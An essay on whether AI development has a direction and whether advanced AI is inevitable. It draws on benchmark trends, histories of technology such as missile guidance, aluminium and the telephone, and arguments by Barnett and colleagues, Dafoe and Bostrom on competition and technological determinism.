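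Even a perfect correlation would answer only part of the objection. It would show that the tests measure something in common, which is a reason to describe the models with one number, but not that people should make that number as high as possible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a stronger case when they question AGI as a goal than they would if they denied that AI systems have become more capable in general.

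They propose that researchers pursue several specific goals, chosen with the help of a wider range of people. If the field does need one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it for many of the same reasons. The call for specific goals is more useful because it leads to answerable questions. A hospital that wants shorter waiting times can use a general index to decide which models to try. It then has to find out whether any of them shortens waits, and whether doctors can still spot its mistakes.

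## What makes a technology's development directional?

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best public model of March 2023 scores 126 and the best of April 2026 scores 159. AI has a direction in the sense that it keeps moving one way along this scale, but the scores don't show what keeps it moving or whether it would continue if people wanted something else. The word "direction" can mean that a technology has come a long way, that it is nearing a destination, that its records keep rising, that engineers keep improving the same few qualities, or that inventions have to arrive in a certain order. Any of these can be true without the others, and some depend on people's goals much more than others do.

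### Distance travelled and distance left

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niiniluoto distinguishes two ways to measure a journey. Someone who wants to get as far as possible from home in Helsinki can look at the distance from Helsinki, while someone who wants to reach San Francisco has to look at the distance left. Each distance determines the other only when only one route connects the start and the end.

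Suppose a traveller's destination is 1,000 kilometres from her home, and she is now 300 kilometres from home. If the only road runs straight to the destination, she has 700 kilometres left. If she could have set off in any direction, she may be anywhere from 700 to 1,300 kilometres from the destination, so she may be further away than when she started.

Comparing new AI models with old ones shows how far AI has come. To claim that AI is getting close to matching people at every mental task, we would also need to place that goal on the same scale and have some reason to think current methods can reach it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, wrote in 1965 that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards the moon. The climber would have been a few metres closer, but to get beyond the top of the tree he would have had to come down and build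 something else. AI systems have since advanced much further than Dreyfus expected, but that progress alone doesn't tell us whether the same methods can match people at every mental task.

There may also be several good routes to the same goal. Niiniluoto points out that people can travel from New York to San Francisco through either Chicago or St Louis. Similarly, two companies could get closer to the same kind of AI while their systems became less alike. Like Kitcher's pianist, researchers may not even have a fixed destination.

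A technology can move away from where it started and towards a particular endpoint without anyone having that endpoint as a goal. Similarly, a log that falls into a river drifts away from where it fell and towards the sea, although nobody is trying to send it there.

### Records that rise by themselves

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described a drunk man who leaves a bar and staggers along the pavement between the wall of the bar and the gutter. Each lurch is as likely to take him towards the wall as towards the gutter. But the wall stops him and nothing stops him at the gutter, so he eventually falls in. Someone who saw only where he started and finished might think he had been heading for the gutter.

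Gould explained the rise in life's maximum complexity in much the same way. The first organisms were about as simple as possible, so their descendants had plenty of room to become more complex and hardly any to become simpler. As species multiplied and varied, the maximum complexity rose, while most living things remained bacteria. The biologist Daniel McShea calls this kind of trend *passive*. In a *driven* trend, changes in one direction are more common across the whole range, even far from any limit.

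In a 1994 paper, McShea suggested several ways to tell driven trends from passive ones. One is to look at the minimum, which should normally rise in a driven trend but stay the same in a passive one. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants, well away from the lower limit, and see whether increases outnumber decreases. John Alroy did this for the fossil mammals of North America in 1998 and found that newer species were on average about 9 per cent heavier than older species of the same genus, which suggests a driven trend in size. McShea found no such tendency in the complexity of mammals' backbones.

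People mostly follow AI through its records, such as the highest score so far on a benchmark. A record is a running maximum, so it can't fall however bad the latest models are. It also tends to rise simply because people keep trying. Suppose every new model's score is a random draw from one normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that nobody ever gets any better at making models:

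| Models so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 115.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 125.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 132.4 |

The record would rise by 17 points, although the typical model was no better at the end than at the beginning. The rise slows because each increase of about tenfold in the number of models adds less than the last. But if the number of new models multiplied every year, the record could keep climbing for many years and slow only slightly.

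Looking only at the best performers can also make improvement look like decline. Gould argued that play had improved in baseball's American and National Leagues, even though nobody there has batted .400 over a season since Ted Williams in 1941. The average stayed near .260, partly because pitchers and fielders improved along with the batters. The differences between players shrank, so the best batter in a typical season was closer to the average than before.

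### Is the trend in AI more than luck?

One way to test whether a technology's development is directional is to count how often new models set records. If scores were random draws from an unchanging distribution, each of the first n would be equally likely to be the highest, so the nth would have a 1/n chance of setting a record. After 100 models, we would expect the next 50 to set only about 0.4 records in total. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the record rises on six release dates between November 2025 and April 2026, when developers released a few dozen models. Some of the margins are too small to mean much, but luck alone would very rarely produce so many records.

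We can also copy the biologists and compare ancestors with descendants. These are Epoch's scores for successive versions in four families of models:

| Family | Versions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT (OpenAI)** | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 | 150.0, 149.7, 153.7, 156.1, 158.2 |
| **Claude Opus (Anthropic)** | 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 143.4, 144.7, 149.9, 155.3, 156.2 |
| **GLM (Z.ai)** | 4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.1 | 141.4, 144.6, 146.6, 149.9 |
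| **Kimi K2 (Moonshot)** | Thinking, 2.5, 2.6 | 145.6, 148.2, 151.6 |

The score rises in twelve of the thirteen steps. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of twelve or more rises would be less than one in five hundred.

Unlike the fossil record, this comparison probably omits failures, because a company that trains a disappointing successor is unlikely to sell it. Each row of the table could therefore list only the attempts that beat the company's previous best. If so, improvements should become smaller or take longer to arrive, because a lucky result is hard to beat. But Z.ai's scores rose by 3.2, 2.0 and 3.3 points in a little over six months.

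Weaker models have improved as well. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146 in March 2026, while the version of GPT-4o that was OpenAI's flagship in November 2024 scored 129. Nobody would choose a nano model to set a record, so this improvement can't be explained by counting only the record-setting models.

The best evidence comes from other organisations catching up. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep their models on their own computers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which it would have been roughly level with the best model in the world. It counted the open model as roughly level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated resamplings of the benchmark scores. The average lag was four months, or six if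 the open model's central estimate had to be strictly higher. On any given date, the best open model trailed the best model overall by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Several other developers keep matching the leading scores within half a year, which we would not expect if those scores had been lucky draws. A similar comparison from 2025 found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

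The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. In more specialised comparisons, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. On the furniture test, AI models' scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Even a seven-month lag would be too short for the leaders' results to be flukes.

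Some developers may be catching up by copying, for instance by training their models on a better model's answers. The lag would then partly measure how quickly methods spread. That matters to a company trying to protect its lead, but it wouldn't make AI's trend passive, because developers have still become better at making capable models.

A driven trend can occur without a goal. North American mammals became heavier without anyone wanting them to, perhaps because larger animals survived or reproduced more successfully. So even if the evidence shows that AI's trend is driven, we can't determine what drives it from that evidence alone.

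### The trade-offs that engineers work on

The economist Giovanni Dosi offered a general explanation of why technologies develop in particular directions in "Technological paradigms and technological trajectories" (1982). A paradigm, a term he adapted from Thomas Kuhn's history of science, is a shared way of framing problems. Engineers who share one agree on which problems are worth solving, which scientific principles and materials to use, and which qualities of a product matter. A trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm, which Dosi describes as movement in the trade-offs between those qualities.

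Suppose a carmaker can build a 60-horsepower engine that burns 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or a 100-horsepower engine that burns 9. Drivers who want more power have to burn more fuel. If engineers then design a 100-horsepower engine that burns 7 litres, they have improved the trade-off. If they do this every few years, a graph of power against fuel will show the industry moving steadily in one direction. But the graph leaves out whatever the engineers weren't trying to improve. For example, engines may have become harder for owners to repair at home over the same period.

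Dosi thought that a paradigm has a strong "exclusion effect", because engineers who focus their effort and imagination on one set of problems become almost blind to others. This is why a trajectory can look natural to the engineers following it, such as those who have spent twenty years on piston engines and already know what a better one would be like.

AI researchers also work within a paradigm, in which they train large models on a lot of data and try to get more capability for the money. Zhu's estimate of what buyers pay for a constant level of capability tracks one of the paradigm's trade-offs, between capability and price. Someone who thought the main problem was to build systems that people could fully understand would have drawn a different graph, and recent years might look much less impressive on it.

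According to Dosi, economic and political forces have the most influence early, while several paradigms are competing. In the early American semiconductor industry, the armed forces and the space programme were important customers that cared more about small size and reliability than price. Once engineers have settled on a paradigm, the trajectory gathers a momentum of its own. This might suggest goals matter only while the path is being selected.

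*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, is a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles, which became far more accurate over about thirty years. Half the warheads from the first American intercontinental missiles would have been expected to land a mile or more from their targets. For the MX missile of the 1980s, that distance was about 100 metres. MacKenzie thought this improvement depended on more than engineers continuing to work on the machines.

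MacKenzie found that missile accuracy kept improving only because particular people and organisations worked to improve it. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT was devoted to making ever more precise gyroscopes and accelerometers, and it had to persuade others to pay for them. Parts of the US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which takes great accuracy. The Navy at first wanted its submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, so it could accept larger errors.

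Airliners used the same basic technology as the missiles, inertial navigation, which works out a vehicle's position from its own measured movements. Once these systems were accurate enough to guide an aircraft across an ocean, airlines had little reason to pay for more accuracy, so manufacturers worked on reliability and cost instead. The technology therefore developed differently depending on whether customers wanted precision or reliability at a low cost.

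MacKenzie concluded that a trajectory is more like an institution than a force of nature. It lasts because people expect it to continue and have an interest in its doing so. If a laboratory believes that its rivals will soon halve their errors, it will try to halve its own, and if the rivals think the same way, everyone's forecast comes true. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes a similar point from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. Whether or not technology drives history, they write, "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences."

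MacKenzie's history can only show so much. Physics limited what the generals could buy, and the engineers might have found that accuracy could not be improved beyond a certain point. Missiles are also an unusual product with very few buyers. But the history is a strong counterexample to the idea that smooth improvement over decades must be independent of what people want. It also shows that the goals can be much more modest than the result, since nobody in 1955 had to be aiming for an accuracy of 100 metres, as long as somebody at each stage wanted to do better than the last missile.

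### Inventions that have to wait for others

Inventions seem to appear partly in an order that has little to do with what anyone wants. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He thought a society had to pass through the age of the hand-mill before reaching that of the steam-mill, master steam before hydroelectricity, and live through the age of electricity before that of nuclear power.

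Heilbroner gave three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier. Technology also seems to advance without great leaps, and we don't find people experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years, which would be hard if inventions arrived at random.

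He also suggested why there should be a sequence. People can build only what their knowledge and workshops allow. A steam engine requires some understanding of steam, but also large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Hero of Alexandria had described a small steam-powered device many centuries earlier, but it was an expensive toy that couldn't produce power cheaply. Charles Babbage's calculator was another machine "born too soon". A new technology also needs many industries to change together, and a society has to accumulate enough capital to support so many specialised trades.

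These reasons are more convincing than the evidence. Technology may be predictable, for example, partly because we know what people will go on wanting. A forecaster who said in 1967 that computers would become smaller and cheaper was relying on customers to keep wanting such computers, as well as on physics. Heilbroner did not claim to have proved anything. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and recognised that it is easy to mistake "after" for "because of". Étienne Fortier-Dubois has since begun to collect evidence by placing major inventions on a timeline with the connections between them, a project he describes in Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. Some connections are surprising, such as the one between revolvers and movie cameras, since the early gunsmiths were presumably not working towards film.

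A set of prerequisites can also leave a lot of freedom. If there are four inventions, and the only restrictions are that A must come before B and C before D, they can appear in six orders: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB or CDAB. If each invention depended on the one before, there would be only one order, and if none depended on any other, there would be twenty-four. Heilbroner needs something close to a single chain, but what he describes looks more like a partial order. Even his example is doubtful, since a hydroelectric plant runs on falling water, as mills did long before steam. A society with fast rivers and no coal might have gone from the water-mill to the dynamo without using steam in between.

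A technology may require earlier ones, but having them doesn't make anyone develop it. Heilbroner accepted this, and limited his claim about the order of development to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". Inventors in France and then in England developed interchangeable parts, but the system didn't catch on in either country because neither the government nor the market had enough use for it. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that society influences where people apply technology, even if the general level of technology follows its own path. But his claim already includes a goal, because it covers only societies that are interested in developing the technology, and that interest needs its own explanation.

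### Two inventors, one invention

Simultaneous invention is the most striking of Heilbroner's three pieces of evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Neither knew about the other, and the industry still uses their process. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses this and similar cases to argue that people have little control over which technologies they develop. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the US patent office, where Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

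The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person, are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) suggests that if inventions are bound to happen, inventors should be interchangeable. He thinks the recurring patterns would give technology a "tilt" partly independent of its inventors.

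However, frequent multiples do not show that every possible invention will be made. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. If they reach at random, we should expect about 368 apples to be picked by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. Merton's counts of 179 doubles and 51 triples are close to the last two figures. But the same calculation leaves another 368 apples on the tree, so multiples would be common even if each round of attempts missed more than a third of the available discoveries.

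Price's comparison of inventors to blindfolded apple pickers is loose. Nobody can count the discoveries that people missed, and a discovery missed one year can be made the next. Inventors also know what others are working on, unlike the pickers. Still, his model shows that simultaneous discovery is less surprising than it looks when many people are searching in the same area.

Inventors who search in the same place often do so because they want the same thing. Chemists had known for decades how to produce small amounts of aluminium, but it was so hard to make that it remained valuable. Hall had heard from his chemistry professor that anyone who found a cheap method would make a fortune. Héroult had been interested in the metal since he was a teenager. Both wanted to make it cheaply, and both could use electrical generators that earlier chemists had lacked.

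Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by using different musical tones, because telegraph companies would pay well to avoid putting up more wires. A device that could carry several tones was already some way towards one that could carry a voice. Historians still argue about whether Bell learned something from Gray's filing. If he did, the case is a weaker example of independent invention. Whittle and von Ohain both wanted aircraft to fly faster than propellers could easily take them, while their countries were rearming.

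These histories suggest that when many people want something and the last missing prerequisite arrives, someone will probably invent it soon, and it may not matter much who. But the goal can be necessary even when the inventor is replaceable. Héroult would still have made aluminium cheap if Hall had chosen another career, but it is much less clear that anyone would have spent years melting cryolite if nobody had wanted cheap aluminium.

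Heilbroner cites a list from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that unintentionally illustrates this. Gilfillan counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive, and twenty or thirty methods of birth control, and he argued that such groups could not have arrived together without a common cause. That seems right, but the methods in each group share a purpose. Finding 21 means of flying would be surprising if technology could develop along only one path.

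A better test of whether the goal matters is to look at places where people had the means but not the desire. Hero's steam device, the interchangeable parts that few people in France wanted, and the optics that Song China did not use to make eyeglasses all suggest that it does. None of these cases is decisive, because some other prerequisite may also have been missing.

### Societies that never met

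Separated societies should provide a stronger test than inventors in 1886, who read many of the same books. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities with street grids and central squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency and monumental stone buildings. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

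This is impressive evidence of convergence, but the sample is smaller than the long list of shared techniques makes it look. Spain borrowed most of its list from the rest of Europe, North Africa and Asia, so the comparison is more like one between two connected groups of societies than one between dozens of independent civilisations.

The Aztecs and the Spanish also shared many goals before they met. Both needed to eat through the dry months, keep warm, store food and move water, and their rulers needed to impress their subjects. Barnett and colleagues say that societies develop similar technologies "when faced with similar problems", and on Kitcher's account a problem must be a problem for someone. Human bodies are much the same everywhere, so cultures can share many of these goals without contact.

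Barnett and colleagues also compare technology with evolution, where squid and vertebrates separately developed eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Clearly, nobody had to aim for this convergence. Physics allows only a few good ways to form an image, and animals that saw better left more offspring. The same demand produced the same general design, but the two kinds of eye still differ in details that matter. The nerve fibres of a vertebrate's retina run in front of its light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit the eye, whereas those of an octopus run behind and leave none.

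Matthijs Maas, who blogs as criticalmaas, looks for cases where societies took different paths. Pacific navigators used stick charts to memorise ocean patterns. Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society in North America, had no writing system. Neolithic people in Britain built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids at Giza, without the farming state we tend to associate with such projects.

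Maas expects determinists to dismiss these cases by saying that the technologies were frivolous, that local materials explain the differences, that the paths were dead ends, or that the societies were not truly technological. To the last objection, he replies that it is circular to define a civilisation as a society that developed certain technologies and then claim that all civilisations converged on them. He accepts that we can learn more from societies similar to our own, but he wants people to weigh the older cases instead of ruling them out in advance.

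This is fair as a rule about evidence, but some of the cases are weaker than others. According to Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a chapter in a history textbook, Inca officials recorded demographic, economic and political information on khipus, sets of coloured and knotted strings. This is a good example of divergence, because the Incas met much the same administrative needs as other empires in a very different way. The absence of wheeled transport in Mesoamerica is harder to interpret. People there made small wheeled figures, so they knew about wheels, but according to the same chapter they had no large animals, such as horses or oxen, to pull a cart. That looks more like the same logic applied to different resources. The lack of animals isn't a complete explanation, though, since one person can push a wheelbarrow.

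Inventions that appear only once are also difficult to classify. Gunpowder seems to have been invented only in China. It may have been an unlikely discovery, or it may have spread too quickly for anyone else to invent it independently. After an invention has spread, we can no longer observe whether others would have found it on their own.

In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner conceded that technical change before capitalism appears "more contingent", and that its path is clearer when an "economic force field" guides it. On this view, we can say more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or the Roman Empire. We should expect roughly this if regular paths come from people pursuing the same rewards. In a market economy, many inventors who have never met are trying to cut costs and sell things, so they tend to push in similar directions. Maas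 replies that older societies were less static than this suggests and that modern ones differ from them only in degree.

The disagreement is partly about how closely we look at technology. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks how different technology would be if we reran history from shortly after our species evolved. He thinks chance would have a large influence. New technologies often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Even 100 components can be paired in 4,950 ways. People explore the combinations haphazardly, and a technology that gets an early lead tends to stay ahead because it attracts more users and research. But some factors limit the influence of chance. Only a small share of the combinations may be useful, people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't.

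Clancy concludes that the timing, order and details of technologies could easily have been different, but that the major ones would probably turn up eventually in some form. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. The khipu and the clay tablet, for example, are very different objects, but both let an official find out who owed tax. Clancy's view also leaves people a good deal to decide, because someone may live their whole life between the earliest date a technology could have arrived and the date it does.

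### Where the goals come in

Prerequisites constrain engineers whatever anyone wants, and a record can rise through luck and repeated attempts. But sustained improvement in a technology depends on goals in a way that the evolution of larger mammals does not. A driven trend in evolution needs only organisms that vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Machines do not reproduce, so people have to make each new engine or AI model, and they have some reason for doing so. As with advances, these goals help cause the direction but are not part of its definition.

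However, the people who move a technology in some direction need not want that direction. Missiles can become more accurate because one engineer wants an interesting problem, another wants a promotion, and a general wants only to keep up with the other side. Two AI companies that want only to keep their customers could likewise push each other to build ever more capable systems. Each company's goals would help to explain the direction, but neither company could change it just by wanting something else.

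## Does it follow that advanced AI is inevitable?

One company may be unable to turn AI in another direction if its rival doesn't do the same. Barnett and colleagues have made the fullest case for a stronger claim, that nobody can. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the entire economy, and they deny that developers can choose between AI tools that help workers and AI agents that replace them. They say these agents "will inevitably be created" because they will be far more useful than the tools, so people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for somebody else to do it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

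We can reconstruct their argument with four premises:

1. Some people want an outcome, such as cheaper goods or a stronger army.
2. A certain technology would bring it about much better than any substitute.
3. These people keep both the wish and the means to develop the technology.
4. Nobody who opposes them can stop them everywhere for long.

So somebody will develop the technology. In the case of AI, Barnett and colleagues say that a machine could in principle do any task. AI could therefore raise productivity in almost every part of the economy, and any country that rejected it would soon fall far behind. Simultaneous invention supports the fourth premise, since stopping one inventor makes little difference if another would get the same result a month later.

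The first three premises all depend on what somebody wants, because a technology is useful or irreplaceable only for someone's purpose. A nuclear warhead is irreplaceable to a general who wants to threaten a distant city, but not to someone without that goal. The argument therefore supports only *conditional inevitability*, the claim that a technology will be developed if certain goals, means and competitors persist.

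A prediction that depends on conditions can still be sound if those conditions are secure. If a cup falls off a shelf, it will hit the floor unless somebody catches it, and in an empty room we can ignore the exception. Barnett and colleagues write as if the conditions for AI were just as secure. They say that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the future course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. But economic incentives, unlike physical constraints, depend on what people want to buy and on laws about what they may own and sell.

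### Which determinism?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three views called technological determinism in "Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism" (1990). The *nomological* view is that the laws of nature and the present state of technology fix what comes next, whatever anyone wants. The *normative* view is that technology seems to run itself because people have come to judge everything by efficiency rather than other values. The *unintended consequences* view is that inventions have effects nobody planned, so nobody is really in control. Bimber thought that only the nomological view deserved the name.

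The image of the stream suggests the nomological view, because water runs downhill without a goal. But the argument about economic incentives is closer to the normative view, because it works only if the people who run companies and governments keep caring a great deal about output and power.

In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg criticizes determinism, which he treats as a combination of two claims. The first is that technology advances along a single fixed path, and the second is that society has to adapt to whatever the technology requires. A review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a phrase for the second claim, that the direction is determined "by the base". Someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, every country might have to go through the same series of machines but still be free to decide who operates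 them and for how many hours.

Feenberg gives the example of British factory owners in the 1840s, who argued that their industry could not do without child labour. Parliament restricted it anyway, and manufacturers got more work out of adults instead. The use of child labour had depended on what the law allowed rather than on what the machines required. But manufacturers kept the power looms, so the case is better evidence that people can change how they use a technology than that they can do without it.

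Feenberg doesn't think the public has much control at present. He says that corporate and military leaders, and professional groups such as engineers and physicians, have far more influence over the design of cities, transport and work than all government institutions put together. On this view, people do steer technology, but only a few of them are in a position to do it.

### Four premises at 90 per cent

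Suppose that someone thinks each of the four premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that the premises are independent. The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

That is a good reason to expect the technology, but it falls well short of showing that the technology is inevitable. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, the person would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

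The premises probably aren't independent. If they tend to be true or false together, the chance that all four are true is higher than 0.66, though it can't exceed the probability of the least certain premise, which is 0.9 here. If no two of them ever fail together, the chance is 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 0.6. With AI, we should expect some of them to fail together. A terrible accident, for example, could reduce demand for AI agents and give opponents enough votes to ban them. The combined probability should then be somewhat higher than 0.66.

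The technology might arrive even if a premise is false, so none of these figures is the probability that it will arrive. For example, researchers could make an advance by accident while studying something else. If the argument is otherwise sound, 0.66 is a minimum for that probability.

A determinist could also object that many groups are trying to build advanced AI, and only one has to succeed. If five companies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. But the companies could all be subject to the same treaty, and they depend on many of the same suppliers for advanced chips. If anything that stopped one company would stop them all, five companies would be no more likely to succeed than one.

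The number of groups able to train advanced AI may also grow as computing gets cheaper. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said he thinks important ideas about neural networks had to wait until computing was cheap enough to make them useful. He also thinks a long delay after that point was unlikely, because any PhD student could then try them. A ban that would work while only five companies can afford to train a system might therefore fail once five thousand can.

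### When competition selects the goals

Dafoe also offers the determinist's best answer to the charge that inevitability depends on goals, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Historians who oppose determinism sometimes say that a technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone to go through it. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may decline a new technology. But if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose its resources to the other, so only the goals that competition allows remain.

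A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that the countries adopting a technology start with 10 per cent of the world's wealth and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the others grow by 2 per cent. After t years, the ratio of the adopters' wealth to everyone else's is

(0.1 / 0.9) × (1.05 / 1.02)^t

which reaches 1 after about 76 years. If the technology let the adopters grow by 30 per cent a year, they would have half the world's wealth in about nine years. This is why it matters so much to the argument whether AI would produce explosive growth or only a useful increase.

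Dafoe thinks many historians overlook competition because they study technology at close range. Over a few years in one workshop, they see people arguing about designs but hardly ever see a war, although wars are common over several centuries. People also try to anticipate the results of competition. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid crashing planes, and a government may similarly modernise its army because it can imagine losing a war.

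His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, the government brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal with if they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again the next year, he said he would bring more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

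Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan had lost the technology of firearms, since villagers still used guns to drive animals from their fields. But the country had clearly fallen far behind in weapons and ships, which is enough to support his argument. The example also shows that a society can sometimes hold out for a long time. Japan did so for some two hundred years, partly because the sea protected it.

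His other example is electricity in Britain, where small local power stations suited people who wanted decisions made locally. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that this system lasted until the Second World War, by which time it had become too expensive. But Parliament had already legislated for a national grid in 1926. The example is therefore better evidence about the effect of cost than about the effect of war, because the British gave up the local system without an immediate military threat.

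Competition selects against a group only if declining the technology puts it at a real disadvantage. The Amish in the United States avoid many modern machines, and their population has been doubling about every twenty years. They can live this way because their country has a modern army and laws that allow it. Dafoe could reply that the selection happens between countries. That is probably right, but it means a strong country can leave people inside it a lot of freedom to decline technology. He accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era and that people now share much more of a global culture. Both changes should weaken the selection, although he thinks it still operates.

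Selection can also work against a technology. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the environment above military and economic competition, because a civilisation can defeat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on. In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argues that in an ordinary arms race, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, but neither side gains by being first to build something that would destroy both no matter who built it. Whether advanced AI is like this is disputed. Still, if a company says competition forces it to build something that it also says may well kill everyone, it has to explain what it would lose by coming second.

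### Everything that can be built

Some people expect advanced AI for a more general reason. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, according to which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease.

The idea behind it is that neglected technologies become easier to develop. Funding one field instead of another may change which capability people gain first. But better instruments and theories in the funded field tend to help with the neglected one, until even a tiny effort is enough to make progress there. People might also get the same capability from a different technology.

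Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never obtain it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides a capability but never do so, even though they continued other research. Barnett and colleagues deny that this second possibility applies to AI, so they can't use the conjecture as independent evidence against that possibility.

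The condition that development continues could also fail. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Critics of Barnett and colleagues have used this case to argue that history sometimes depends on one person. A nuclear war could have stopped most research for a very long time, and the conjecture doesn't apply if that happens. However, the case doesn't show that a different officer would have changed which technologies are possible or useful.

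Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given decade. It then has about a 65 per cent chance of arriving within a century and more than a 99 per cent chance within five centuries. It would be practically inevitable, but most people now alive would probably never see it.

The conjecture is also limited to capabilities. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, and on chance. So if he is right, and it is possible to automate nearly every job, people will one day be able to do it, but they won't necessarily do it.

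### Technologies that people have held back

The obvious way to test a claim of inevitability is to look for technologies that people could have developed or used, and had reason to, but didn't. Nuclear power is a common example. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France still got most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Barnett and colleagues answer that this restraint is easy because other energy sources work about as well and cost about the same. They say nuclear weapons are the proper test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

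But whether coal is a good substitute for uranium depends on what people want. It is reasonable for somebody who wants cheap electricity on a windless night, but terrible for somebody who also wants to limit climate change. Many people's goals have changed since 1980, even though the physics of coal and uranium hasn't.

The history of nuclear weapons supports Barnett and colleagues on whether a technology will arrive, but the record is more mixed on whether it can be controlled. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Several others could build them but haven't, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

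Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning seems to be a counterexample. They reply that a clone takes decades to grow up, so cloning offers no quick advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. This is a fair point about cloning, but in making it they concede that a feasible technology can go unused for about a generation. People who want more time to make AI agents safe would welcome a delay that long.

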